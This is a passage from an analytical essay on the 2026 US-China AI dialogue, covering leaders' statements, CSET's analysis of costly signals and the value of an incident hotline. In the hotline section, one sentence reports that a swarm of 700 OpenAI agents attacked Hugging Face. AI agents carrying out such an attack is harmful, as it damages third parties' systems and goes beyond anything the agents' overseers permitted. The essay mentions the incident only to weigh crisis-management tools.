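Trump has made clear that he does not want the talks to slow American companies. On the morning of the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Three days after the White House published the agreement, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. He said the United States was ahead of every other country and he wanted "to keep it that way", according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The day before, the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, had rejected a moratorium, saying "we'll lose the race to China".

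Bessent has been more open to going further. In the November speech he said that the need to engage in "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced. That wording could cover limits on pace or automated research, but it commits nobody to them. After Shenzhen, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

Xi has not proposed such limits either. At the White House he said the two countries should ensure AI development is "always under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). A government could accept this principle and still build as fast as it liked. The phrase could become important if Beijing defined it to rule out fully automated AI research, as the scientists' red lines of 2024 did. But Xiao Qian, who works at a Tsinghua University security centre, says Beijing has yet to set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue. China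 also has its own ambition to lead, and its national AI plan of 2017 set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Trump was therefore partly right about China's position. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) conclude in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country is ready to slow down but that the two still have plenty to discuss.

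### Many speakers, many audiences

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, applies the four kinds of costly signal to AI. It also discusses "multivalent signaling", which means sending more than one signal at once. These signals can support or contradict each other, and contradictions are likely in AI because companies do much of the work and their goals may differ from their governments'. Foreign officials who don't know the industry well may also misread a company's announcement.

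In September 2026 American signals conflicted. On the 8th, three government agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, probably with "Chinese government awareness". On the 12th, Amodei warned in his essay on slowing the race that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Two weeks later the White House announced a dialogue with China in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The menu on that web page lists "Lead the World in AI" first among the president's top priorities.

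Amodei had to persuade Americans that slowing down would not give China the lead, and Trump was speaking to voters and technology executives when he promised to stay ahead. But Chinese officials can read all of these statements and have no simple way to tell which describe policy and which are salesmanship, so a cautious official will plan for the most threatening one.

CSET cites the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", built around human rights and privacy, as a well-meant signal that can backfire. It shows commitment to those values, but it may also alienate partners who do not share them and expose the government to charges of hypocrisy.

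A rival can take even an offer to talk as a sign of weakness. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. If Chinese leaders share that view, they may expect to get a better deal by waiting. Some in Washington have been suspicious of Chinese gestures too. Xiao Qian reports that they saw the new World AI Cooperation Organization as a rival to an American-led grouping.

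CSET suggests that compatible messages from officials and company leaders would make commitments more credible. That would be hard to arrange in the United States now, since Amodei wants a legal speed limit on self-improving AI and the president opposes strong regulation. CSET also makes the more practical suggestion that governments discuss costly signals with their competitors in advance, so that each side knows how the other would interpret a given step. The new dialogue would be a natural place to do this. For example, an American official could ask whether Beijing would find a cap on compute more reassuring than a pause in training.

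### How much is the talking worth?

The pledges are weak by all three tests. Outsiders can see that leaders have met but cannot see what officials do afterwards. Either government can stop answering the other's messages within a day. An aggressive state would also be willing to join a dialogue that limits nothing. Suppose a rival sees a 30 percent chance that a state is aggressive, and thinks a restrained state would join such a dialogue 90 percent of the time and an aggressive one 85 percent. If the state joins, the rival's estimate falls only to 29 percent.

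A rival could learn more from how a state uses the incident channel. Suppose a restrained state would report 90 percent of its serious incidents, and an aggressive one only 70 percent because some would expose secret work. If the state reported five out of five, the rival's estimate of the probability that it is aggressive would fall from 30 percent to about 11 percent. This works only if the rival learns of the incidents independently, since otherwise it could not know whether the state had left any out. An aggressive state could also report every harmless accident and hide an important one.

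Supporters of the channel mostly defend it as a way to handle crises. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have had only hours to decide whether the United States was responsible. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel does not require the two countries to trust each other first, because it rests on shared vulnerability. The channel could also help if a Chinese training run failed mysteriously and officials suspected American sabotage, although the United States would also use it to deny sabotage it had committed.

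Sceptics doubt that anyone will answer the phone. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the channel is easily achievable but notes that it leaves out the companies, which would usually be the first to know of an accident. On reducing competition, he expects that "little will change".

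The pledges also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen they were "never going to have a problem" while both were running their countries. That assurance doesn't cover the next American president, who takes office in January 2029. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, sees the new working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make the relationship less personal, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

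Working-level contact could be most valuable as preparation for limits that governments will not yet discuss. In 1958, five years before their governments signed a test ban, American and Soviet scientists estimated what monitoring posts could detect. American and Chinese engineers could likewise test whether power meters or network taps reveal a large training run, without either country promising to stop one. Xiao Qian proposes a joint technical group, though it would cover model testing and incident reporting, not compute. The first difficulty may be getting its members together in person. Researchers from the two countries have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and some worry that taking part could make later travel harder, so Xiao Qian suggests meeting online or in third countries.
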